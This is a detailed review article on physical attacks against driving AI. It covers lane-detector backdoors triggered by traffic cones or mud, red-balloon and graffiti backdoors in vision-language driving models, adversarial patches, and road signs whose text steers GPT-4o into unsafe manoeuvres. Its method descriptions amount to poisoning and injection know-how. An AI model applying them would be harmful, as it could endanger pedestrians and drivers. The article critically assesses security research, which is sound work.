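Many cars still have more conventional lane keeping, which has trouble even without an attacker. In *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) tested recent production cars and found that faint markings made the systems less effective, and that merges and intersections often led to unintended lane departures or disengagements. Intersections are also where the Tesla followed the stickers. Limited steering torque made the cars run wide on sharp bends, though the same limit should slow any swerve that a false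 line causes.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) compared four major types of lane detector and found that their accuracy scores on standard benchmarks did not reflect how robust each one was to attack when it had to steer.

In the broadest test of published attacks on recent production cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three attacks that hide traffic signs from detectors and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They computed the patterns on public substitute models and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both hiding stop signs from the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared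 with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

Memory may be part of the explanation. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for as little as one second, and did so for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. Memory helps an attack that creates a false sign, because one brief detection is enough. But memory can't fully explain the results, because the car without it also resisted all the attacks, and the car that was fooled by two of them had it.

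The earlier *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial system in real driving. This is compatible with the newer results, because individual products can be very vulnerable even though success on one car is a poor predictor of success on another.

The 6.67% figure should not be applied to lane keeping. Jing and colleagues developed their pattern on the same Tesla model they attacked, so it never had to transfer. A false lane line also differs from a hidden sign in that the car must keep detecting it through a whole manoeuvre. And the sign tests ran at 5 mph on a parking roof, which gave the car many more chances to detect a sign than it would have at normal speed. The figure is still a reason not to assume that a pattern computed on public models will work on a production car.

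There is little newer physical evidence on lane keeping itself. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) studies how lane detectors can mistake bright shapes within shadows for lane markings. It reports violation rates of up to 100% in simulation with openpilot, and a real-world test in which a car fitted with a Comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot, left its lane. The researchers optimised the shadows against three research detectors, so the result is stronger evidence about lane detection as a technique than about the software in a typical new car.

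Tesla's answer in both cases was that the driver is there to intervene. Whether drivers do so depends partly on whether they can tell when the system is having trouble with the lane. Yang, Ding and colleagues examined 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving, without attacks, in 13 production models from three manufacturers. They estimate that the dashboard indicated that lane lines were lost in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. A false line could give drivers even less warning, because the system would still detect a lane and the display would presumably look normal.

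## Traffic cones as a planted trigger in lane detection

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) altered a small part of the training data for lane detectors. The trained detectors found the right lines on ordinary roads, but when two traffic cones stood in a particular arrangement in front of the camera, they reported lines that led out of the lane. The Tesla stickers and the openpilot patch, by contrast, misled lane detectors that nobody had tampered with.

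### How a few altered images create a backdoor

A lane detector learns from camera images on which people have marked the lane lines. Training reduces the total error over all these examples. If some of the examples are poisoned, the total has two parts:

total error = Σ error( *f*(*x*), *y* ) + Σ error( *f*(*x* with trigger), *y*′ )

The first sum covers the clean images *x* with their correct lines *y*, and the second covers the poisoned images, which show the trigger and are labeled with false lines *y*′. A network that outputs *y* without the cones and *y*′ with them has a low error on both sums, so normal training tends to produce that rule, and the attacker does not need to change the training code. Without a shared feature such as the cones, the false lines would contradict the rest of the data, and the network would mostly treat them as noise.

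Networks can also learn such rules by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learned from clean data and that an attacker could exploit in much the same way.

Ordinary validation doesn't detect a backdoor because its trigger is too rare to appear in the test images. A common trigger would also disrupt the system's normal operation and raise suspicion, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*.

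Even a few triggered images in the test set would do little to reveal the tampering. Han and colleagues used TuSimple, a public collection of highway images with 2,782 test images. If three of those contained the trigger and the detector got every line in them wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary variation between training runs is larger. One of their clean detectors scored 95.38%, and the same type of detector trained with 20 poisoned images scored slightly higher, at 95.59%.

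### Why cones and not coloured pixels

Most earlier backdoors used a block of altered pixels as the trigger, which on the road would require access to the camera data inside the car. Anyone can put an object beside a lane, but Han and colleagues needed a trigger that looked natural there and almost never occurred by chance. Traffic cones are common enough that neither a developer looking through the images nor a passenger would find them odd. The particular arrangement of the cones made the trigger rare, and the group found no example of it in common driving datasets.

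The study tested four lane detectors that work in different ways. SCNN classifies each pixel as part of a line or not, LaneATT adjusts a set of preset candidate lines, UltraFast selects a position for each line in every row of the image, and PolyLaneNet fits a curve to each line. In the threat model, the attacker doesn't know which type the victim will train.

To score the attack, the group measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction that the detected lines imply.

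| Detector | Backdoored, no cones | Clean, with cones | Backdoored, with cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 1.2° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.6° | 0.9° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.5° | 0.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 3.1° | 24.0° |

The clean detectors barely reacted to the cones, which confirms that the cones are a trigger and not a patch. The figures for the backdoored detectors are averages over versions trained with 20 to 100 poisoned images out of 3,626. Twenty poisoned images were enough to cause average errors of 15.8° to 24.6°.

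These angles should not be used in the formula for sideways drift. People mark lane lines as points in the camera image, so the angles apparently measure directions in that image, which perspective distorts, not the car's heading on the road.

Han and colleagues also give a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but that figure does not appear in their tables. In an appendix they report that the conventional success rate was very low. They attribute this to the measure, which counts every line in the image although the attack changes only the lines of the car's own lane. The objection is fair, but it leaves the angles as the main evidence that the attack works.

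Anyone who checks a poisoned image can see the false lines, so the group built a second version in which the annotations look correct. At full size, each poisoned image shows a normal road without cones. When the training software shrinks it to the size the network needs, it becomes a picture of a different road with the cones, and the annotation no longer fits. Detectors trained on such images had average errors of 21.3° to 34.9° when the cones were present.

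For the physical test, the group ran backdoored detectors on a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The cones caused the small vehicle's detector to misclassify a right turn as a left turn, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This shows that the error can change how a vehicle steers, but the group doesn't report how many attempts it made.

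### What changes of light and viewpoint do to the trigger

A car's view of a cone changes from frame to frame with distance and angle, and from day to day with the weather. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the cone attack and tested it under such changes, alongside their own attack, BadLANE. Its trigger is an irregular brown patch that looks like mud on the road or the lens. They trained the attack to work with patches of many shapes, in many places and lighting conditions.

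In the main test, the attacker wants the detector to report every line too far to one side. The success rate is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of the attacker's false positions. These are the results for LaneATT:

| Change to the test images | Cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Different position of the trigger | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Different viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
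| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |
| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |

A success rate of 51% probably means that the attack failed altogether, not that it worked half the time. Two older kinds of trigger scored between 52.6% and 53.1% on PolyLaneNet in every condition, including the unchanged images. Such constant results suggest that the backdoor never formed and that roughly 53% of the points count as successes even without one. If so, sunlight and shadow completely removed the effect of the cones on LaneATT.

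Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that makes all the lane lines disappear. Some failed triggers scored as low as 5% on it, which makes the comparison between triggers clearer. Averaged over all the conditions, the cones scored 34% to 47% on the four detectors, and BadLANE scored 91% to 97%.

The trigger depends on the cones' position partly by design, because Han and colleagues wanted to keep ordinary cones from setting it off. An attacker who wants a trigger that works from any position has to give up some of that protection against accidental activation. A detector that reacts to mud of almost any shape may also react to real mud, so a developer who tests on dirty roads would be more likely to notice the problem.

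### 57% on closed roads

BadLANE's advantage did not carry over to the next study. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called DBALD, which uses an image generator to blend cones or mud more naturally into the training images. The team, some of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Changan, compared the attacks on TuSimple and on CULane, a dataset of busier city scenes. On CULane with LaneATT, BadLANE averaged 54.6%, the older cone attack 63.7% and DBALD 76.4%. Zhang's and Liao's groups each found their own attack to be the best on average, which is common in this kind of research and a reason to treat the rankings with some caution.

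For a physical test, the team photographed real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and ran a backdoored LaneATT on 100 of the images. The attack's success rate was 57%. When the team added simulated effects to the photographs, the rate was 45% with rain, 48% with blur and 49% with occlusion. On 50 photographs of real mud, it was 62%.

On digitally edited CULane images, the same detector and type of attack scored between 70% and 74% with cones, depending on the lighting. Liao and colleagues say that a lower rate on real roads is expected because they did not retrain the model on the physical scenes. That is plausible because the edited test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and the same software drew the cones in both, whereas on the closed roads the surroundings and the cones were both new to the detector. The experiment can't show which of these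 mattered more. A detector that performs poorly on unfamiliar roads would place many points wrongly with or without a trigger, and those points would miss the attacker's positions too.

The 57% is a share of lane points, as in Zhang and colleagues' scoring, so it does not mean that the attack worked on 57 of the 100 images. The weakest triggers in the CULane comparison scored about 47% on LaneATT for this type of attack. If a failed attack would score about the same, the real cones had a modest effect, and the results with rain, blur and occlusion are hard to distinguish from no effect. The team shows photographs in which the detected lines have clearly moved, so the backdoor did work in some scenes. But without an untampered detector's score on the same 100 photographs, the 57% is weak evidence of how often it worked.

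### From a wrong line to a driven path

A wrong lane line matters only if the car follows it. Sato and Chen (2022) examined how well the usual 20-pixel measure predicts whether the car will in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. They attacked four detectors with a road patch (not a backdoor) in 100 one-second driving recordings and simulated how far a car with openpilot's steering controller would drift from the centre of the lane.

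| Detector under attack | Points within 20 pixels | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

SCNN had the most accurate lines, but the car drifted less with PolyLaneNet. Within each detector, the correlation between accuracy and drift under attack was weak, between −0.27 and 0.08. The accuracy measure weights all points equally and all lane lines equally, although nearby points and the edges of the car's own lane matter most for steering.

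Without an attack, the correlations between accuracy and drift were about −0.6. Sato and Chen treat this as a second failure of the measure, but a negative correlation is desirable, because drift is an error and should fall as accuracy rises. Their argument against the measure therefore applies to images under attack, which are also the images the backdoor studies use it on.

How long an error lasts also matters. *LSM* (2024), a proposed safety score for lane detection, counts a sideways error only if it continues over a minimum distance along the road. The angles in the cone study and the percentages for BadLANE and DBALD include no such condition, because they come from separate images.

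Of the three backdoor studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues counted the results of actual drives. They ran a backdoored LaneATT on a JetBot, a small hobby robot, which drove along a straight stretch of indoor track at 1 km/h. The robot made 60 runs in each of three conditions. It left its lane in 4 runs with a clean track and lens, 55 with mud-patterned stickers on the track, and 49 with dirt on the lens. The rates did not fall much when the team tilted the camera or brightened the light.

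Those are large differences, but all 180 runs used the backdoored detector. Dirt on a lens could disturb a clean detector too, so the experiment also needed runs with an untampered detector, on the same track with the same dirt, to show how much of the effect came from the backdoor. Han and colleagues made that comparison on images but not with their vehicle. Liao and colleagues tested only on photographs and did not use the output to drive a car.

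### Who could poison a carmaker's data

All three attacks require altered images in the training set. Han and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that sells driving data or marks lane lines for the carmaker. Liao and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the attacker can access the original training data and knows the detector the victim will use. Their attack also worked without knowledge of the detector, but using that knowledge to choose where the trigger went raised the success rate on one detector from 69% to 77%.

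Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems how much access outsiders have. About 9% worked for carmakers or their suppliers. Of all respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and 6.6% said that the data were public. They also found that most backdoor research assumes control over 10% to 30% of the training data, which was uncommon in practice. The main BadLANE and DBALD results assume 10%. BadLANE was weaker at 1% but still worked, with an average on the four detectors of between 67% and 88%, compared with 83% to 95% at 10%.

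If a carmaker records its own data, an attacker would most likely get in through an insider or the labelling company. A labelling company normally returns only annotations. To plant the cones, it would also have to change the images, which the carmaker could detect by comparing them with its original recordings if it kept them. Inspecting the images is less reliable. When Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones. Carmakers whose planners learn directly from recorded human driving may have no lane annotations to falsify, in which case this attack would not apply.

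A carmaker that buys a finished model is in a weaker position. Reese and colleagues' programme concentrated on inspecting models after training because buyers often have little or no view of the training data. A supplier could plant the backdoor or unknowingly pass one on from a public model or dataset. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune third-party models, which means training them further on their own data. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened the BadLANE and DBALD backdoors but did not remove them.

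## Language-model drivers: planted triggers, printed patches and written signs

Driving systems built on vision-language models can inherit a backdoor, as fine-tuned lane detectors can, because they often start from a large model that someone else trained on images and text from the internet. Engineers hope the model's general knowledge will help a car in rare situations that driving data hardly cover.

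Five of the seven attack studies discussed here use images from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, which makes them easier to compare than most. But nearly all of the studies score only the language model's answers, and in many designs other software must process those answers before the car moves.

### From a question to a manoeuvre

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the structure of a vision-language model roughly as

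answer = *L*( *V*(images), *T*(prompt) )

The vision encoder *V* converts the images into lists of numbers, *T* does the same for the text prompt, and the language model *L* generates an answer from both. In a car, the prompt normally comes from the developer. DriveLM, a research design that several of the studies build on, gives the model images from six cameras and a chain of questions about what is ahead, what it will do next and how the car should respond. The final answer is a manoeuvre such as "brake" or "turn left".

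*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes hybrid systems in which a vision-language model makes the high-level decision, such as "brake", and a conventional planner that runs much more often turns it into precise control signals. Vision-language-action models output the trajectory directly, without this step.

Each kind of attack affects a different part of the formula. A planted trigger depends on weights that someone altered during training. A patch corrupts the output of *V*, so *L* receives a false description of the scene. With a written sign, *V* can work correctly and pass the sign's words to *L*. *L* then receives both the sign's text and the developer's text as input, and nothing in this structure guarantees that *L* will distinguish between them.

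### A red balloon and a sudden acceleration

Ni and colleagues imagine a dishonest supplier who controls the model completely before the carmaker gets it. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, trains the model to recommend sudden acceleration or braking whenever a chosen everyday object is in view. They tested traffic cones, balloons, footballs, roses and fire hydrants as triggers.

The team used image-editing software to add the object to recorded road scenes, and a language model to rewrite the normal answers to include the harmful action. The training set also contained the unaltered scenes with their normal answers, so the object was the only reliable sign of which answer to give. When the team left them out, the trained model recommended the harmful action for almost every image, with or without the object.

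In the best-known result, a tampered version of LLaVA-1.5, an open general-purpose model, recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding red balloons. On nuScenes images with digitally inserted objects, the success rate ranged from 57% to 90%, depending on the model, the object and the action. The backdoor therefore also worked with real balloons, whereas the cone trigger in lane detection lost much of its effect when real cones replaced edited ones.

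The paper gives two figures for how often the same model recommends sudden acceleration when there is no balloon: 0.3% in the introduction and 1.1% in the main results table. Either rate would be low for an image benchmark but high for a car. If the model made one decision per second and its errors were independent, a rate of 1.1% would mean a sudden acceleration without a balloon about every 90 seconds, and 0.3% would mean one every five or six minutes. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, but a developer would still have a good chance of noticing the problem on a test drive. Standard question-answering benchmarks are much less likely to reveal the backdoor, because the tampered models scored within half a percentage point of the clean one on them.

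All of these figures are for text answers, and the experiments did not include a planner. In a hybrid system, the conventional planner would receive "accelerate suddenly" as a request and might reject it if a pedestrian were in the way.

### Reflections that lengthen the answer

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) delay a model's answer while leaving its content mostly unchanged. They fine-tuned two models on DriveLM data after blending faint reflections, such as a car or a bicycle, into 10% of the training images. They paired these images with answers that began with a long, irrelevant passage. The tampered model still gives its normal answer, but only after generating such a passage, so the car receives the answer late.

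The trigger was much less reliable than the balloon. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the irrelevant passage. In one setting, the average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. This average probably understates the effect on individual answers, because the trigger worked only 28% of the time in that setting. If the other answers kept their usual length, each affected answer grew by about

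(228.8 − 176.7) / 0.28 ≈ 186 words

At an assumed 50 words per second, generating 186 words takes nearly four seconds. A car at 15 m/s travels about 56 m in that time. Liu and colleagues also inferred the delay from the number of words.

The danger of the delay depends on the rest of the system. A conventional planner that can brake by itself could still do so while it waited for the answer. Limiting the answer's length would expose the attack but also cut off the useful part, which comes last.

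### Graffiti that needs a translated question

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, trained two small question-answering models to give the attacker's answer when graffiti on a building is in view and the question is in a different language from usual, such as Chinese instead of English.

The paper contradicts itself about how much training data the attacker has to poison. The abstract says that poisoning 10% of the data gives 90% success, while the list of contributions links the same 90% to a rate of 2.5%. According to the detailed results, neither is right:

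| Share of data poisoned | Success, smaller model | Success, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 86.7% | 90% |

The 90% figure is the larger model's average across three poisoning rates. That model never gave the attacker's answer to clean test questions, while the smaller one gave it to 0.19% of them on average. Every individual success rate in the paper is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each may have been measured on as few as 20 questions. If so, a difference of 10 points could come from just two answers.

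The graffiti also contributes very little. Averaged over the same poisoning rates, the graffiti alone worked 12% of the time on the larger model and 30% on the smaller one, compared with 95% and 85% for the translated question alone. Adding the graffiti to the question lowered the average on the larger model from 95% to 90%.

Wang and colleagues argue that the graffiti makes the trigger more specific, and on the smaller model it did reduce false activations slightly, from 0.36% to 0.19%. But the prompt comes from inside the car, where a roadside attacker who paints a wall can't translate it, so the relevant figures for that attacker are the 12% and 30%.

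### A stop sign that is not there

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make untampered models act on a stop sign that did not exist. They asked each model what a moving car should do next and gave it five options, including braking and going straight on. An attack counted as a success only if a separate language model judged that the tested model had explicitly based its action on the false sign. The rule is sensible because otherwise the attacker would get credit whenever a model braked for a real pedestrian.

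The team computed the patches on versions of CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, then tested them on other models. The method pushes the features of the patched image towards those of an image with a stop sign. Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder, so a patch that produces stop-sign features in one encoder can do the same in others.

On these planning questions, the patches succeeded 38.5% of the time on LLaVA-v1.6-13B, 37.4% on GPT-4o and 23.3% on QVQ-Plus, a model that reasons at length before answering. The lowest rate for any model was 10.3%. Two earlier patch methods, both developed for object detection, never exceeded 7.4%. This fits the idea that a pattern that disrupts a detector doesn't necessarily change a language model's decision.

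These rates are for digital patches, each computed for a single known image. A real attacker would not know exactly what the camera would see. Guo and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them in ten real scenes. The printed patches worked in one to three scenes, depending on the model, and the digital versions in two to five. Ten scenes are too few for a precise rate.

The team used only general-purpose models, leaving out driving models such as DriveLM and Dolphins because it considered them overfitted to narrow datasets. They may be, but a car is more likely to run a model adapted for driving than a general-purpose one.

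### Patches against three driving models

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues at Clemson University tested a patch attack on three models adapted for driving. Dolphins answers in free text, OmniDrive adds three-dimensional positions to its text, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before deciding what to do. The attack is black-box, but computing a patch takes thousands of queries.

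The tests placed the patches on roadside advertising in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the attacker wanted the model to recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and in the other, turning right into a concrete barrier beside a highway. Across both scenes, Dolphins recommended the attacker's action in 76.0% of frames, OmniDrive in 73.5% and LeapVAD in 75.0%. Without a patch, the models recommended an unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames.

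The longest unbroken run of wrong recommendations averaged six to eight frames, or roughly three to four seconds at two frames per second. A filter that ignores brief errors would not have removed these runs.

Some of the wrong decisions came with scene descriptions that still mentioned the danger. With the patch in view, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, down from 94.6%, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These shares add up to 116.6%, so at least 16.6% of frames must have had both. The team counted mentions by searching for keywords, though, so a sentence such as "no pedestrian ahead" could count as one.

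The success rates are about twice as high as the best in *PhysPatch*, which is not surprising because the Clemson patches were not restricted to faint changes and the team tuned them with many queries in the same simulator it used for the tests. The study also lacks a control with an ordinary advertisement or random pixels in the same place. Such a control matters because a random poster had some effect by itself in the phantom-vehicle experiments on object detectors. Although Fernandez and colleagues call the tests closed-loop, they score recommended actions frame by frame and report no collisions or driven paths.

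An attacker at the roadside will usually not know which model a passing car runs. The same group therefore tested each patch on all three models. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report these success rates for the pedestrian scene:

| Patch computed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
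|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Across both scenes, patches succeeded 58% to 74% of the time on models they were not made for. In the paper's table, patches transferred at higher rates between OmniDrive and LeapVAD than between Dolphins and LeapVAD, and LeapVAD's patch worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself. These results don't support the group's explanation that patches transfer especially well between Dolphins and LeapVAD because their vision encoders are closely related, while OmniDrive's encoder gives it some isolation. The paper also measures transfer by dividing the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one. It gives this ratio as 0.85 for LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, but the table's rates give 72.1 / 71.7 ≈ 1.01.

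Small differences between the models probably mean little. Each combination had five trial drives per scene, and OmniDrive's rate under attack in almost the same pedestrian scene is 84.4% in one of the two papers and 71.8% in the other. The broader finding that patches often transfer between these models is better supported, but it covers only three open research models in one simulator. When researchers tried sign-hiding patterns from public models on production cars, nearly all the patterns failed.

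### Signs that the model reads

Burbano and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, gave DriveLM's questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, along with images in which a wrong manoeuvre could cause a collision. Each image contained a legible sign telling the car to go on or to turn.

The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the developer's prompt and can query the model. A language model generates short phrases, and an automated search looks for the combination of phrase and colours that works on the most images. On images not used in the search, GPT-4o chose the attacker's manoeuvre 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL2.5 chose it 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

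Nobody has tampered with the model, so a sign of this kind is not a trigger. Like a patch, it is visible, localised and partly computed. But an ordinary patch works through visual features that mean nothing to a person, whereas people can read the sign, and much of its effect comes from the meaning of its words. Translation changes nearly every pixel of the text but keeps the meaning, and in the published examples GPT-4o also recommended a left turn when the words were in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English.

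The sign's colours matter as well as its words. In one example, GPT-4o did not follow a sign that said "Proceed" but did follow one with the same word in different colours. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, plain black-and-white signs worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time on average, compared with 84% when the search also chose the colours. Part of that gap may come from the wording, because the 66% seems to cover every phrase on the shortlist and not just the best one. Plain black-and-white text should already be easy to read, so the colours probably do more than make the words legible, and the attack may work partly as a patch.

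It is also unclear whether the model takes the words as an order. In a test with a small robot car, GPT-4o noted that the vehicle could collide if it moved forward, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another case, it justified a left turn by referring to the traffic signal. These explanations read as if the model had mistaken the sign for a legitimate part of the road, though a model's stated reasons are not always the real cause of its answer. (A mismatch between the stated danger and the chosen action could itself serve as a warning.)

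This ambiguity makes signs hard to defend against. A model that ignored all text would also miss temporary road signs and the boards that road workers hold up. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation, which is much harder than filtering out words.

For the robot car, the team printed the signs and put another vehicle directly in front, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the vehicle ahead and in 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. The rates for InternVL2.5 were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. These figures are based on the models' commands for photographs taken with the robot's camera, and the paper does not report how often the robot actually drove into the obstacle.

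The study's only closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to choose a roof to land on. With no sign, it always chose the safer roof, but it landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign saying it was safe.

The team also tried an ordinary patch on the landing task, with full access to the model. A patch of moderate size succeeded 10% of the time, and one that covered most of the image succeeded 40% of the time. This suggests that words mislead such a model more efficiently than computed pixels do. But the patch test used a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, which may explain some of the difference.

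### Access, success and transfer

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Success | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red balloon | Full control of the model before delivery | 92% of 100 photographs | No effect unless tampered with too |
| Reflection | Part of the training data | 0% to 46% | No effect unless tampered with too |
| Graffiti and translated question | Part of the training data, and the prompt in the car | 75% to 100% | No effect unless tampered with too |
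| *PhysPatch* | Public substitute models | 10% to 39% on planning questions | Already included: every result is a transfer |
| Clemson patches | Thousands of queries to the model | 74% to 76% of frames | 58% to 74% |
| Written sign | Queries to the model, and its prompt | 82% (GPT-4o) and 51% (InternVL2.5) | Not tested |

The success column can't be used to rank the attacks. An unnecessary reaction to a stop sign, a long answer and an acceleration towards a pedestrian are very different outcomes, and the studies count different units, from single photographs to frames of a car's approach.

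Of the three attacks, planting a trigger requires the deepest access, but the attacker then needs only a balloon, and every car with the tampered model is vulnerable. A patch can also work on other companies' models, which matters more to an attacker who can't choose the car. *CHAI* uses "transfer" to mean that a written sign worked on new images. The team ran a separate search for each model and did not try one model's sign on the other. Some transfer between the models seems likely because both can read, but InternVL2.5's weaker response is a reason not to assume much.

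Printing seems to weaken patches more than signs. Patches in *PhysPatch* succeeded less often when printed than as digital images, while GPT-4o followed printed signs about as often as digital ones. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The difference is plausible because faint computed patterns depend on details that printers and cameras lose, while letters are designed to stay legible in poor light and at an angle.

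Most of the evidence is text written by the models. The balloon, reflection, graffiti and *PhysPatch* studies scored answers to questions about images. The Clemson studies scored recommended actions in a simulator, and the sign study scored commands, except in the drone landing. None of the seven papers measured the path of a car that followed the model's decisions.

### How much the driving depends on the image

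All three attacks rest on the assumption that the camera image determines what the model does. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested this assumption on Impromptu-VLA, a 3-billion-parameter model that outputs a trajectory. They degraded the camera image in several ways, with no attacker involved, and measured how much the driving changed.

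Impromptu-VLA receives one front camera image and a text prompt with the car's current motion and its history over the previous three seconds. The team replaced the image with random noise or removed it. In milder tests, they blurred it or discarded part of the encoder's output. They also shuffled that output, which kept the visual content but moved it out of place.

The tests covered open-loop driving on nuScenes, where the score is the distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and closed-loop driving in NeuroNCAP, a simulator for dangerous situations that counts collisions and departures from the road. Some kinds of image damage changed the driving little, while others, especially those that disturbed the spatial arrangement, could strongly affect safety. The pattern differed between the two kinds of test.

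A likely reason is the shortcut that Guan and colleagues describe in other planners, which rely more on the car's recent motion than on the image. Recent motion can be enough to score well in open-loop tests on an ordinary stretch of road. But it doesn't show a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, so a model that neglects the image will then drive into danger even without an attacker.

This makes the attack results harder to use. A model that answers a question about a photograph has little else to go on, so a balloon, patch or sign can easily dominate its answer. A model that also receives its recent motion may react less to the same pattern. If so, success rates for text answers would overstate the effect on trajectories, at least on quiet roads. But a small change in an open-loop score would be weak evidence of resistance to attack, since the score might hardly change even if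 the camera were disconnected. He and colleagues tested only one model, and others may depend on the image more. Researchers who attack trajectory-producing models could check this dependence with little extra work by also reporting each model's performance with a blank image.

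## Riders and vehicle manoeuvres as planted triggers

A fixed mark looks different in every frame as a car approaches, and the cone trigger in lane detection lost much of its effect when the viewpoint changed. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in object detectors. A planted mark worked up to 87% of the time at the size and place the detector had learned. When they moved similar marks around the whole image, the average success rate was about 4%.

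An attacker can train the model on many versions of the mark, or choose a trigger that depends less on exact pixels, such as a cyclist or an overtaking manoeuvre, which remains the same trigger when the distance or weather changes. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead, because the relation between two objects changes less with light and viewpoint than colours and textures do. Its backdoor in an object detector worked more than 98% of the time in real videos with varied lighting, angle and distance.

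The drawback for the attacker is that people ride bicycles and overtake every day, so ordinary traffic may set off the response.

### A planner that reads a forecasting model's features

A video world model is a network that learns to predict how a scene will continue. One open example is VaViM, which Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) describe in *VaViM and VaVAM*. It converts each video frame into 576 codes from a fixed visual vocabulary, then predicts the codes one at a time:

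P(video) = ∏ P( *qᵢ* | *q₁*, …, *qᵢ₋₁* )

where *qᵢ* is the *i*-th code. Training needs no human labels, because the recording itself contains the right continuation. The team used more than 1,800 hours of driving video. To predict well, the model has to represent where things are and how they move, which is also what a planner needs to know.

VaVAM adds a planner that takes VaViM's internal features and a route command and outputs six waypoints for the next three seconds. It was trained on recorded human driving. The planner does not use the predicted images, so "the planner sees a clear road" is only shorthand for what happens in the attack below.

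### The rider who vanishes from the forecast

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in VaViM by poisoning some of the video clips used to fine-tune it. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in yellow approaches the car in the earlier frames and is absent from the later ones. VaViM learns that this particular rider disappears. The attacker changes neither the planner's own training data nor its code.

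The team tested the attack on nuScenes clips with the rider edited into all four input frames, which cover about two seconds. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of VaViM on clean clips only.

| Model and object | Missing from the forecast | Plan drives on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Tampered model, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
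| Tampered model, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Tampered model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

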